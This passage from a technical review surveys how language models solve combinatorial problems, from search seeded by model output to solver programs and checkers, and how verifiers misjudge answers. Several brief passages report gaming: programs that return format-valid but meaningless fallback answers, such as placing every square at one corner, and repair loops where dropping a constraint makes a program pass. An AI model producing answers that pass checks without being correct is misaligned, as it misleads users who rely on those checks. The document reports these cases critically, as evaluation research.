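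A guaranteed repair operator is easy to write for Sudoku because a program can solve any ordinary 9×9 puzzle quickly. But a proper puzzle has only one solution, so the operator returns the same grid whatever the model wrote.

Even without a guarantee, a program can start a search from the model's candidate. Wang and colleagues did this with Feasibility Jump, the search described earlier. When no single change reduces the violations, Feasibility Jump gives the broken constraints more weight and continues. In the four-vertex example, a similar search that changes one colour at a time would give the A–B conflict more weight until changing A to colour 1 became worthwhile. That change would create a conflict with C, which the search could resolve by changing C to colour 2.

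On solvable three-colouring instances, the search succeeded within 30 seconds in 98.56% of runs when it started from the fine-tuned model's best-of-eight output, compared with 94.98% from random starts. Starting from a single attempt by the fine-tuned model did not improve the success rate (94.80%). Best-of-eight starts also reduced the average search time from 2.12 to 0.96 seconds, but producing the eight candidates took about 17 seconds per graph, so the whole process was much slower than searching from a random start. Wang and colleagues did not test whether random starts would do as well with 17 more seconds of search.

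The case for starting from the model's output is stronger for minor embedding. Searches that started there succeeded in 91.40% of runs, compared with 87.16% from random starts, and the average gap was 10.00% instead of 16.73%. Producing the candidates took only about four seconds.

### A model trained to guess and backtrack

A model can learn to carry out the search as it writes, instead of passing a finished candidate to a search program. In *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025) trained a small, 42-million-parameter model to solve Sudoku this way. Each token is a complete move, such as "row 3, column 5, digit 7". The training examples are records of a program that fills in every cell whose digit follows from simple rules and guesses when no such cell remains. When a cell has no legal digit left, the program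 marks a dead end and returns to the last guess.

The model solved 98.9% of 100,000 random puzzles. An earlier model with the same architecture, trained on records without guesses, solved about 67%. The new model marks dead ends itself, so it detects its own mistakes before it fills in the whole grid.

A second version makes one guess and restarts if the simple rules don't then complete the grid. It solved 99.8%. The best-of-N formula applies well here because each restart is a fresh attempt at the same puzzle with the same chance of success. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model makes guess *i*, and *S* is the set of guesses that lead to a solution, the average number of attempts is 1 / Σ_{*i*∈*S*} *p*ᵢ. Giannoulis and colleagues trained the model to minimise the logarithm of this average. The median puzzle then took 1.5 guesses, compared with 2.2 under the more usual objective.

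The same method reached 99% on a variant of 3-SAT after it was trained on that problem. Giannoulis and colleagues note that guessing and backtracking quickly becomes impractical as problems grow, and that their one-guess version relies on a property of random 9×9 Sudokus that larger problems may lack.

### Using verifiers in training

Developers can also use verifiers during training to compute rewards or select examples. Jiang and colleagues first trained LLMCoSolver on solutions from conventional solvers, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for feasibility and quality. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised single-sample feasibility from 54% to 92% for orienteering and from 59% to 80% for vehicle routing, but only from 89% to 91% for tours. FALCON's training instead compares the best feasible sample for each instance with the other feasible ones, giving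 more weight to pairs whose objective values differ more. Without this stage, its gap rose from 0.92% to 1.85% for tours and from 3.52% to 5.89% for vehicle routing.

Tang and colleagues' method, LAFT, uses a programmed scorer to select training examples. Qwen2.5 32B first solves 100 problems of each type inside Lyria. LAFT then trains Llama 3.2 3B on the initial candidates, the crossovers that beat both parents, and the mutations that improve on the original. When the trained model ran inside Lyria, it solved 10% of the test Sudokus, up from none, and its average score rose from 10 to 66. The best alternative scored 26. Selecting good answers was not enough by itself, since a model trained on the top-scoring fifth of Qwen's direct answers scored 16 on Sudoku with best-of-300, while one trained on all of them scored 26. LAFT's advantage may therefore come from showing the model how to improve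 a candidate, which is its task inside Lyria.

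## When the output is a program or a constraint model

A language model can also write an algorithm or a constraint model and leave the solving to other software. A constraint model lists the unknowns and the rules, and a general-purpose solver searches for a solution. Access to solvers raised accuracy considerably on MathConstraint, as described earlier. A solver will not skip a city or miscount a load, but it solves the problem as written, which may differ from the user's problem.

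### How a missing constraint gets through

Take again the five-vertex graph with edges 0–1, 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–0 and 0–2, and three colours. Suppose the language model writes this program in MiniZinc, a language for stating constraints that many solvers accept:

```
array[0..4] of var 0..2: colour;
constraint colour[0] != colour[1];
constraint colour[1] != colour[2];
constraint colour[2] != colour[3];
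constraint colour[3] != colour[4];
constraint colour[4] != colour[0];
solve satisfy;
```

The edge 0–2 is missing. A solver could return the colouring 0, 1, 0, 2, 1, with these results:

| Check | Typical errors it finds | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| The program compiles | Misspelt names, wrong syntax | Pass |
| It runs | Crashes, missing data | Pass |
| The solver finds a solution | Contradictory rules, searches that take too long | Pass |
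| The output fits the schema (the required format) | Wrong length, text in place of numbers | Pass |
| The solution satisfies the original problem | Missing or wrong constraints | Fail: 0 and 2 match |

Only the last check uses the original graph. Even that check can miss the flaw, because 18 of the 30 colourings that satisfy this program also give vertices 0 and 2 different colours. If the solver returns one of those, the answer is correct even though the program is wrong. A reusable program would read the edges from a data file, and the equivalent mistake would be a loop that stops one edge early. Running that program on several graphs would probably expose the error.

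An extra constraint can make a solvable problem look impossible, which a missing constraint cannot do because removing a rule never removes a solution. If a program listed all six real edges and also the nonexistent edges 0–3 and 1–3, the solver would find no colouring and the third check would fail. If the program added only 1–3, 12 colourings would remain, all valid, so the answer would be right despite the error. In an optimisation problem, an extra constraint can exclude the best solution, and the solver will then report a worse one as optimal.

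### CP-SynC's four stages

For colouring, the last check is the edge loop described earlier. Many users have only a description in prose and no verifier. Song and Cohen (2026), in *CP-SynC*, present a system for this situation. Three calls to a language model each produce a MiniZinc program, and three more each produce a checker. Every program then goes through four stages:

1. **Syntax.** The MiniZinc compiler has to accept the program.
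2. **Solver status.** The solver has to find a solution within 30 seconds.
3. **Output format.** A short Python function, also written by the language model, converts the solver's values into the required format, which has to match exactly.
4. **Meaning.** The three checkers test the solution, and a majority have to accept it.

When a program fails, the language model gets the error message and can revise the program up to four times. Each revision starts again at the first stage, because a change that fixes one problem can cause another. A program must pass the first three stages. At the fourth, the language model receives the checkers' code along with the errors they report, and may judge that the checkers are wrong. Finally, three further calls compare the remaining programs, and a vote selects one.

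The second stage treats "no solution" as a failure, so a correct program for an impossible instance would go back for repair. The repair prompt includes an instruction to keep all required constraints, but the surest way to make such a program pass is to drop one. This doesn't affect the published results, because every benchmark instance has a solution. Anyone with instances that may be impossible would need to change this stage.

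Song and Cohen counted errors by stage for five language models from 2024 and 2025. Syntax errors were the most common and format errors the least common, with solver failures and checker rejections in between. It makes sense that format errors were rare, because a solution reaches the format check only after the solver has produced clean values. The count of checker rejections includes correct solutions that were rejected, so it overstates the number of constraint errors the checkers found.

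### Checkers written from the description

To write a checker, the language model lists the constraints in the problem description and writes a Python function that tests each one. The function raises a specific error when a test fails, for example when two queens share a row of a chessboard. The prompt contains the description and the input and output formats but not the candidate program, so a mistake in the program can't influence the checker. The model may still misread an ambiguous sentence in the description the same way when it writes the program and when it writes the checker.

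Song and Cohen tested the checkers on the benchmark's reference solutions, where any rejection is a false alarm. They also asked each language model to look for flaws in the correct reference program.

| Language model | Checker rejects a correct solution | Reading rejects a correct program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.7% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.7% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 36.0% |
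| Qwen3-Next | 25.3% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 26.0% | 72.0% |

The written checkers did better in every case, although judging a program is a different task from judging a solution. If the three checkers each wrongly reject 25% of correct solutions and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote would wrongly reject about 16%. Shared misreadings would raise that figure.

These figures cover only false rejections. Some of the checkers could also be too lenient, as with the FrontierOR checkers described earlier, but Song and Cohen don't report how often the checkers accept wrong solutions.

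Their experiments with parts of the system removed give a better idea of how useful the checkers are. The table shows the share of 100 problems solved, averaged over three runs.

| Parts in use | Qwen3-Next | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One program, no repairs | 47.7% | 22.0% |
| One program, up to four repairs | 69.0% | 41.3% |
| Three programs, most common solution | 78.0% | 64.3% |
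| The same with checkers, choosing the program that passes most | 77.7% | 63.7% |
| Three programs and a final vote, no checkers | 78.7% | 65.0% |
| Everything | 82.3% | 67.0% |

Most of the improvement came from repairing errors in the first three stages and from writing several programs. Checkers made no difference without the final vote and added 3.6 and 2.0 points with it, though those gains could be chance with only 100 problems. Song and Cohen suspect that the language models sometimes damaged good programs to satisfy faulty checkers, and that the vote helps because the voters can discount a bad checker.

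Starting over also worked better than repeatedly repairing the same program, as in the experiments on proofs. With a budget of 64 calls, Gemini levelled off at about 52% when it kept revising one program, but reached about 66% when it started again after every four failed repairs.

### How syntax errors hide constraint errors

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the most syntax errors of the five language models but few errors at the solver and checker stages. Song and Cohen think it often used up its repair attempts on syntax errors, so its programs never reached the stages that could have exposed other mistakes. Its low error counts at those stages are therefore not evidence that it understood the problems well.

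Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, give figures for the size of this effect. They had language models write programs in answer set programming, a logic-based language in which a program states facts and rules and a solver finds the sets of statements that satisfy them. After each run, the model received the solver's output and either revised the program or accepted the answer. Four reasoning models each attempted 300 hard logic puzzles and Sudoku variants, producing 1,200 programs.

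| Final program | No revisions | Up to ten revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 360 | 18 |
| Runs out of time | 17 | 9 |
| Gives a wrong answer | 117 | 127 |
| Has no solution | 116 | 104 |
| Correct | 590 | 942 |

With revisions, the share of failures caused by syntax errors fell from 59% to 7%. Nearly all the other failures that remained were errors of meaning, in which the program either gave a wrong answer or had no solution. The number of these errors hardly changed, from 233 without revisions to 231 with them.

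Revision seems to have removed some errors of meaning too. Of the 840 programs that compiled at the first attempt, 28% had an error of meaning. If the other 360 had the same rate, they contained about 100 more that would show up only once the programs compiled, so fixing only the syntax would have left about 333. The actual figure was 231, which suggests that revision removed roughly 100 on balance. The programs that failed to compile were probably for harder puzzles, in which case revision removed more.

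One of Ishay and Lee's examples shows how a language model can find a missing constraint by reading the solver's answer. In a puzzle about six houses, each house has one resident with one occupation, and each occupation belongs to one house. The first program required exactly one house for each occupation but not exactly one occupation for each house. It compiled, and the solver returned an answer in which the person in house 1 was both a lawyer and an architect. The language model then added the missing rule for occupations and the other categories, and the next answer was correct.

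A wrong answer that looks plausible is harder to catch than such a contradiction, and in this system the language model makes the final decision to accept an answer. Over all 1,000 problems in the study, which also included planning and other kinds of reasoning, 5.1% of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted were wrong, compared with 37.3% for DeepSeek-V3. Ishay and Lee call this the false-accept rate, but it does not measure what share of the wrong answers were accepted.

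Programs with no solution are difficult for a different reason, since there is no answer to inspect. Ishay and Lee suggest giving the language model a set of conflicting rules, like the unsatisfiable cores described earlier.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SemOPT*, also found that semantic errors are harder to fix than syntactic ones. On a benchmark of industrial optimisation problems, three rounds of self-review by a language model corrected 66.7% of syntactic errors but only 21.4% of semantic ones. The reported accuracies suggest that the benchmark has only 42 problems, so both percentages are based on few errors. They also count programs that the solver finds infeasible as syntactic errors. Under that definition, Ishay and Lee's syntactic errors would fall from 476 to 122, not from 360 to 18.

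One remedy is to train a small language model to score how well a program matches the problem description. Its training examples include correct programs that have been given deliberate mistakes but still run and return a number. If a new program scores too low, the system searches for a better one, starting from the overall modelling strategy and not just the code. The system reached 64.3% accuracy on the industrial benchmark, compared with 59.5% for the best alternative, a difference of about two problems.

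### Provided answers and correct answers

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Wang and colleagues who tested three-colouring, measured how often a program returns a wrong answer in the right format. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, they expanded CP-SynC's 100 problems to 4,577 instances and reported results for the 2,565 that a reference solver settled within 256 seconds. For each problem, a language model wrote one program, which ran on all of that problem's instances.

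The programs took three forms. In plain Python, the language model had to write the search itself. In the other two, it stated the constraints, either in Python through OR-Tools, a Google library that includes a solver, or in MiniZinc, which used the same solver.

An answer counts as "provided" if the program returns output in the required format within 256 seconds, and as "correct" if it also passes the reference verifier, which tests optimality where there is an objective. Wang and colleagues call the ratio of correct to provided answers "fidelity". These are the results for GPT-5.3-Codex:

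| Form | Provided | Correct | Correct / provided | Wrong, of all instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 78.1% | 63.4% | 81.2% | 14.7% |
| Python with OR-Tools | 78.6% | 70.2% | 89.3% | 8.4% |
| MiniZinc | 56.5% | 52.2% | 92.4% | 4.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 also produced the most correct answers with OR-Tools and the highest ratio of correct to returned answers with MiniZinc. OR-Tools is therefore the better choice for a user with a verifier, which can discard the wrong answers. Without a verifier, the ratio matters more because it is the chance that a returned answer is right.

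However, the case for MiniZinc is weaker than the ratios suggest. Its programs answered far fewer instances, and those may have been the easier ones. A fairer comparison would use only instances that both forms answered. An appendix also puts the share of wrong answers for GPT-5.3-Codex with MiniZinc at 12.5%, while the main results imply 7.6%. If the appendix were right, MiniZinc would be slightly less reliable than OR-Tools for this language model.

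When its search runs out of steps, a plain Python program can return anything that fits the format, a weakness the other two forms mostly avoid. For a puzzle about packing squares into a larger square, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a program that gave up on large instances and placed every square at the same corner. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a similar fallback for a chess puzzle, with a code comment about hoping for the best. Both outputs pass a format check, although an error message would have been more useful.

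The process for revising programs could not catch any of this because it never tested whether the answer was correct. It tested only whether a program ran on a small instance and returned output in the right format, and then whether it finished a harder instance in time. Four rounds of revision could therefore fix crashes and slow searches but could not reveal a missing constraint. Wang and colleagues compared the first working version of each program with the final one and found gains of at most 3.5 percentage points, almost entirely on instances where the first version had crashed or broken the format.

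Asking for speed sometimes introduced constraint errors. When the prompt also encouraged efficient search, DeepSeek-V3.2's ratio with OR-Tools fell from 83.9% to 67.8%, while the two stronger language models changed little overall. But on one problem, GPT-5.3-Codex added an unproven upper limit that ruled out the true optimum on some instances, and the share of correct answers fell from 100% to 43%.

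### Missing constraints and wrong constraints

Wang and colleagues identified the causes of most of the infeasible answers from the OR-Tools programs. Of these, 38% came from dropped constraints and 36% from output that didn't follow the verifier's conventions. In another 16%, the language model had substituted a familiar problem for the real one. For example, the travelling purchaser problem lets the buyer skip cities, but two language models wrote programs that forced a visit to every city, as in the travelling salesman problem. The remaining 10% came from misread codes in the data, such as a fuel cost of 0 interpreted as "no road" when it meant a free move.

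These percentages count instances, and one faulty program can fail on dozens of them. The audit covered 12 problems, and 24 programs produced the failures, so a different choice of problems could easily change their order.

Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, found a different mix of errors. They inspected programs for scheduling meetings, planning trips and solving logic puzzles, and sorted the semantic errors into missing constraints, wrongly defined constraints and misuse of the solver. Most were wrongly defined constraints, which made up 95% of the errors by Qwen3-32B. Many were simple misreadings, such as mistaking the start of a time slot for its end. The two studies may differ because Wang and colleagues used longer descriptions, in which a rule is easier to overlook, and because some of Wang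 and colleagues' other categories would count as wrongly defined constraints in this study.

In this study too, the language model was asked for a revision only if the program crashed or found no plan, not if the plan was wrong. The error reports could therefore help it fix contradictory constraints, but not a misread time slot that still left room for a meeting.

Writing a program was also no better than answering directly in most of Amonkar and colleagues' comparisons. On some trip-planning problems, DeepSeek-R1 worked out an itinerary in its reasoning and then wrote a program that only printed it. Such a program compiles, runs and fits the schema, but contains no constraints to inspect.

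Writing a program helps more when the search is hard. On Ishay and Lee's largest logic puzzles, with 12 houses and 12 categories, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none directly but solved all of them by writing programs, and the two methods used a similar number of output tokens.

### Solved examples as a test

Unlike most of these revision loops, an older method showed the language model the expected solution when its program gave a wrong answer. *PuzzleBench* (Mittal, Kartik and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark, later known as FCoReBench, with 31 combinatorial problems and a few small solved instances of each. For each problem, GPT-4-Turbo wrote one Python program that passed the constraints to a solver. The system then ran the program on the solved instances. If the output was wrong, GPT-4-Turbo saw the instance and the expected solution and could revise the program.

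Four rounds of this feedback raised accuracy on new and usually larger instances from 60.48% to 80.98%. Repeating the whole process five times and keeping the program that did best on the solved instances raised it to 93.55%. GPT-4-Turbo is long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the method could expose errors that a compiler or solver cannot. For example, the solved instances revealed a mistake in the first program for finding a group of vertices that are all joined to one another. The program wrongly required every neighbour of a chosen vertex to be in the group as well.

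When an instance has several solutions, a correct program may return a different one from the example. Mittal and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying every solution to each small instance. For larger instances, which can have too many solutions to list, they wrote a verification script for each problem. Increasing the number of examples per problem from seven to ten gave no further benefit.

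## When the detector is wrong

A detector can apply its rules correctly and still give the wrong verdict. The parser may misread the model's output, the rules may not match the task, or the instance may have no solution. In each case the detector runs normally, and the statistics usually count the result as a model error.

### Misread answers

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) describes detector errors in unusual detail. In its benchmark, models must write a response that obeys up to twelve rules at once. Most are writing rules, such as avoiding a letter, but a few are logic puzzles. A program checks each rule.

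An audit of the 30 verifiers in an early version found that 5,733 of the 55,962 reported failures, or 10.2%, were questionable. About 26,700 of the 82,628 checks passed. If those passes and the auditors' objections were all correct, the verifiers rejected about 18% of correct results.

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notes added by the model | 3,721 | An essay avoids the letter j, but a note at the end mentions "j" |
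| Markdown | 892 | Asterisks for bold type hide the first letter of a sentence |
| Code blocks | 503 | Full stops inside code count as ends of sentences |
| Numbered lists | 379 | "1." counts as a sentence |
| Logic grids | 234 | The puzzle has several solutions, but the verifier accepts one |
| Ordering puzzles | 126 | The parser cannot read "one. Mouse, two. Rabbit" |
| Variant formats | 124 | Bullets are asterisks where the task asked for dashes |
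| Scene descriptions | 92 | The output has "is above" where the verifier expects "above" |

Notes account for 64.9% of the 5,733 cases and markdown for 15.6%. The counts by cause add up to 6,071, presumably because some cases have two causes. Vasileva accepts that the variant formats may be real failures.

The first four causes mostly affect rules about writing, such as sentence counts. A Sudoku verifier doesn't check such rules, so these percentages should not be applied to combinatorial problems. The most common cause is still relevant because any parser has to separate the answer from the text around it.

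To remedy this, Vasileva had models put the answer between two tags and checked only the text between them. But some models quoted the instruction, including its tags, before answering, and the program checked the text in the first pair of tags instead of the answer. This affected more than 7,500 results before Vasileva changed the program to use the last pair. If there are no tags, the program checks the whole output. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of its outputs, so the program often checked the model's reasoning as if it were the answer. The model's score of 42.1% of rules satisfied is therefore a poor measure of its ability.

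The logic puzzles are closer to the problems considered here. In a logic grid, the model uses clues to work out which person has which pet and colour, and answers in JSON. Vasileva checked a later version of the benchmark and found that the parser read everything from the first opening brace to the last closing brace, which fails if the output contains two JSON objects, such as a draft and a final answer. The parser caused 1,051 false failures, or 19.2% of all failures on these puzzles. Correcting it would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate from 15% to 59%. Vasileva corrected it before the final analysis.

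In an ordering puzzle, the model sorts items using pairwise comparisons. The parser missed answers that had several items on one line or numbers in brackets. About 27% of the sampled outputs marked as failures were correct. The sample contained at most 20 outputs, all close to passing, so the share among all failures could be quite different. Vasileva did not correct this parser, so the published success rate of 36% is too low by an unknown amount.

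### Conventions that the prompt leaves open

Sometimes the parser reads an answer correctly but the verifier requires a different notation. In the audit of OR-Tools programs described earlier, Wang and colleagues attributed 270 of 750 infeasible answers to such mismatches. Their examples include whether a tour should list the depot once or twice.

The clearest case is kidney exchange, in which patients with incompatible donors swap donors in a cycle. For each patient–donor pair, the program has to output which pair comes next. For a pair not in any swap, the programs from all three language models output the pair's own number. The verifier rejects this, and it marked 108 answers to this problem as infeasible.

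Wang and colleagues count these answers as mistranslations by the language models, although they note that problem descriptions rarely specify such conventions. When models from three different companies adopt the same convention, the description is at least partly responsible for the mismatch. Each model's programs ran on 2,565 instances, so if all 270 answers were otherwise right, accepting them would raise the average share of correct answers by a modest 3.5 percentage points.

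The simplest remedy is to include an example of the required output in the prompt, with at least one unused item. A parser can also convert equivalent answers to one form, for instance by deleting the last entry of a tour if it repeats the first. This is safe only if the answer could not have meant something else in its original form.

### Rules that do not match the task

In Vasileva's first audit, 106 of the 189 logic grids had more than one valid solution, but the verifier accepted only the one it had stored. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each have a different pet (a cat, a dog or a fish) and a different colour (red, blue or green). The clues are that Bob has the dog, Alice has red and Carol has green. These clues determine every colour, but Alice could have the cat and Carol the fish, or the reverse. The clues don't indicate which of these two solutions the verifier has stored, so it may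 reject a valid answer.

Even a perfect solver would have averaged at most 72% if it chose at random among the valid solutions. It would match the stored solution on all 83 puzzles with only one valid solution, but at most half the time on the 106 ambiguous ones, giving a maximum of (83 + 53) / 189.

Testing an answer against the clues, as Vasileva's current verifier does, avoids rejecting valid answers that differ from the key. A program could also find the ambiguous puzzles in advance by checking all 36 possible assignments of three pets and three colours. Comparing answers with a key works for a Sudoku that has a single solution, but not for graph colouring, where swapping two colours turns one valid colouring into another.

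Rules can also be too lenient. An audit of failures cannot reveal this, so Vasileva also audited the passes. One rule required a certain number of code blocks, and 82.4% of the responses that passed it contained only empty blocks. The published description of this verifier requires the blocks to have content, so either the program did not follow the description or the description is newer than the program.

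Another rule required sentence lengths that read the same forwards and backwards, such as 8, 12, 20, 12 and 8 words. In one example, Llama 3.1 405B repeated its first three sentences in reverse order at the end, which guaranteed a pass. Claude 4.7 Opus wrote seven different sentences, was off by one word in two places and failed. Llama broke no stated rule, so the verifier correctly accepted its answer. If the benchmark was meant to require different sentences, the prompt and the verifier both needed another rule.

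### Instances without a solution

When a puzzle instance has no solution, a verifier correctly rejects every candidate, but a benchmark is wrong to count those rejections as failures by the model. Critics showed that Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) did this with some of its River Crossing puzzles, which had no solution.

In this puzzle, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. An actor may not be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six actor–agent pairs and a boat for three people, no plan works:

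1. Suppose there are agents on both banks after a crossing. Every actor must then be on the same bank as their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs.
2. The boat cannot carry all six agents at once, so any plan has to pass through such a position. The first time it does, at most three agents have crossed, which leaves at least three pairs on the starting bank.
3. Someone has to bring the boat back. Either one complete pair returns, which leaves at least four pairs on the starting bank, or all the agents return.
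4. From four or more pairs, the next trip can take only one complete pair, because two pairs are four people. Moving all the remaining agents would also take at least four seats. There are therefore always at least three pairs on the starting bank after a forward trip, and the plan can never finish.

If a problem has no solution, a model that correctly answered "impossible" would get the same zero as one that wrote an illegal plan, unless the benchmark accepts that answer.

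Random generation is likely to produce instances that have no solution. Vasileva's program discards combinations of rules it recognises as contradictory, such as exactly 50 words in six sentences of at least ten words each. It discarded about 32% of random combinations of four rules and 98% of combinations of twelve. The remaining combinations may still have no solution, because the program recognises only the kinds of conflict that someone listed. For graph colouring, a generator can guarantee a solution by assigning the colours first and then adding edges only between vertices of different colours. However, graphs made this way may be easier or harder to colour than other random graphs.

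Claims that an instance is impossible need checking too. Vasileva included 444 tasks with deliberately contradictory rules. One pair of rules requires that each sentence be longer than the last and that short and long sentences alternate. A response with three sentences cannot satisfy both, but one with two sentences can if the short one comes first. Six responses met both rules this way, though no response satisfied every rule of any task in this group.

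### Lyria's colouring scores

Tang and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini's colourings with Lyria scored an average of 97 out of 100, yet none was correct. The earlier objection to the 0% success rate assumed that the graphs had about 18 edges, but that rate is hard to reconcile with the average score for any graphs with nine vertices, however many edges they have.

Three colours divide the vertices into three groups, and only edges between different groups are free of conflict. At most 27 pairs of vertices can be in different groups, which happens when each group has three vertices. Suppose a colouring has at least one conflict. If the graph has 28 or more edges, at most 27 are free of conflict, so the score is at most 27/28, or 96.4. If it has 27 or fewer, at least one is in conflict, so the score is at most 26/27, or 96.3. A colouring that uses a fourth colour loses at least a sixth of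 its score, so it gets at most 83.3.

If each of the 50 colourings had a conflict or an extra colour, their average would be at most 96.4, which rounds to 96. The reported average is 97, so at least one colouring had no conflicts and used no more than three colours. With about 18 edges per graph, about 15 or more of the 50 colourings must have had no conflicts.

One possible explanation is the colour labels. A correct colouring may use only the labels 0, 1 and 2, but the penalised score only counts how many different colours appear. An otherwise valid colouring labelled 1, 2 and 3 would therefore score 100 but count as incorrect. Lyria stops as soon as a candidate scores 100, so it would return this colouring without trying to correct the labels.

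This could explain some of the zeros but probably not all of them. In the paper's colouring results, all 22 combinations of model and method have 0% correct. This could explain all of those zeros only if every conflict-free colouring ignored the permitted labels, which the prompt lists.

A bug in the correctness test fits this pattern better. If the test used the faulty formula for excess colours described earlier, it would reject every colouring. Comparing the text "0" with the number 0 could have the same effect. Running the test on one valid colouring would show whether it can return a pass.

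It is also possible to put a lower limit on the share of graphs that have no valid three-colouring. Let *X* be the number of groups of four vertices that are all joined to one another. Its average is about two, as noted earlier (126/64, to be exact), but a few dense graphs with many groups could account for most of that. The average of *X*² shows how uneven the distribution is, and here it is about 11.97. A standard inequality then gives:

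P(*X* > 0) ≥ (average of *X*)² / (average of *X*²) = 3.88 / 11.97 ≈ 32%

At least 32% of such random graphs are therefore impossible to colour, which would be about 16 out of 50. The true share may be much higher, because the inequality is not exact and a graph can be impossible to colour without containing such a group.

GPT-4o-mini may therefore have done well despite the 0%. If half of the graphs had no valid colouring, and the best colouring of each of those had one conflict, the highest possible average score would be about 97. GPT-4o-mini would then have coloured nearly every graph that has a valid colouring. Trying every colouring of each graph would give the best possible score to compare with the model's.

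### How to test a detector

Most of these errors would show up in a few simple tests. The example below uses the earlier graph with edges 0–1, 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–0 and 0–2, and the colours 0, 1 and 2. The tests are:

- **A known solution.** 0, 1, 2, 0, 1 is valid, so the verifier should accept it.
- **The same solution with the colours exchanged.** 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 is also valid.
- **One planted error.** 0, 1, 0, 2, 1 has a conflict on the edge 0–2 and nowhere else.
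- **A forbidden label.** 3, 1, 2, 3, 1 has no conflicts and uses three colours, but 3 is not an allowed colour.
- **Every possible colouring.** The verifier should accept exactly 18 of the 243 lists of five digits from 0 to 2. There are six ways to colour the triangle 0, 1, 2, and each leaves three ways to colour vertices 3 and 4.

The table gives the results for a correct verifier and four faulty ones. An asterisk marks a wrong result.

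| Test | Correct verifier | Skips the last edge | Compares with a stored solution | Counts list entries as colours | Counts distinct colours, ignores labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 0, 1 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject* | Accept |
| 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 | Accept | Accept | Reject* | Reject* | Accept |
| 0, 1, 0, 2, 1 | Reject | Accept* | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 3, 1, 2, 3, 1 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept* |
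| All 243 lists | 18 accepted | 30 accepted* | 1 accepted* | 0 accepted* | 18 accepted |

No single test catches all four faults. The known solution exposes only one of them, and the full count misses the last because none of the 243 lists contains a forbidden label. A complete set of tests would include one planted error for each of the six edges, a list that is too short, and a list that is too long.

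A planted error should be the only error in its candidate. Otherwise the verifier may reject the candidate for a different reason, and the test will not reveal a missing check. Vasileva's impossible tasks have this weakness. No response passed all the rules of any such task, and Vasileva concludes that the verifiers are "airtight". But a response fails if it breaks any rule, so a rejection under one rule can hide a lenient check for another, and even a verifier that rejected everything would pass this test.

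Exchanging colours should not change the verdict. Neither should reversing a tour, if distances are equal in both directions. For example, the five-city tour 0, 2, 3, 4, 1, 0 and its reverse, 0, 1, 4, 3, 2, 0, should both pass with length 20. This test does not apply to problems with time windows, because a legal route can become illegal in reverse. Exchanging the digits 1 and 2 in both a Sudoku puzzle and the candidate should also leave the verdict the same. Exchanging them only in the candidate should cause a rejection, as in the earlier 4×4 example with changed clues.

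A second checker can find errors that the first checker's author did not think of. Its author should have read the task but not the first checker, and should use a different method if possible. For example, one graph-colouring checker could check each edge, while the other groups the vertices by colour and looks for edges inside each group.

Agreement between two checkers is weak evidence that they are accurate if the comparison leaves out the difficult cases. In Vasileva's first audit, rewritten verifiers agreed with the originals on 99.98% of 25,000 checks, but that figure excludes verdicts the audit had already flagged as questionable. A language model also agreed with all 300 verdicts in a separate sample. About 7% of all checks had been flagged, so a random sample of 300 should have contained about 20 of them. Either the sample left them out or the language model failed to detect them.

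The later check was more productive because it concentrated on failed outputs that had received at least 80% partial credit. It found the faults in reading tags, logic grids and ordering puzzles, and one in splitting text into sentences. For combinatorial problems, a similar check could concentrate on candidates with a single reported error and on instances that every model fails. An exact solver can show whether those instances have a solution, at least when they are small.
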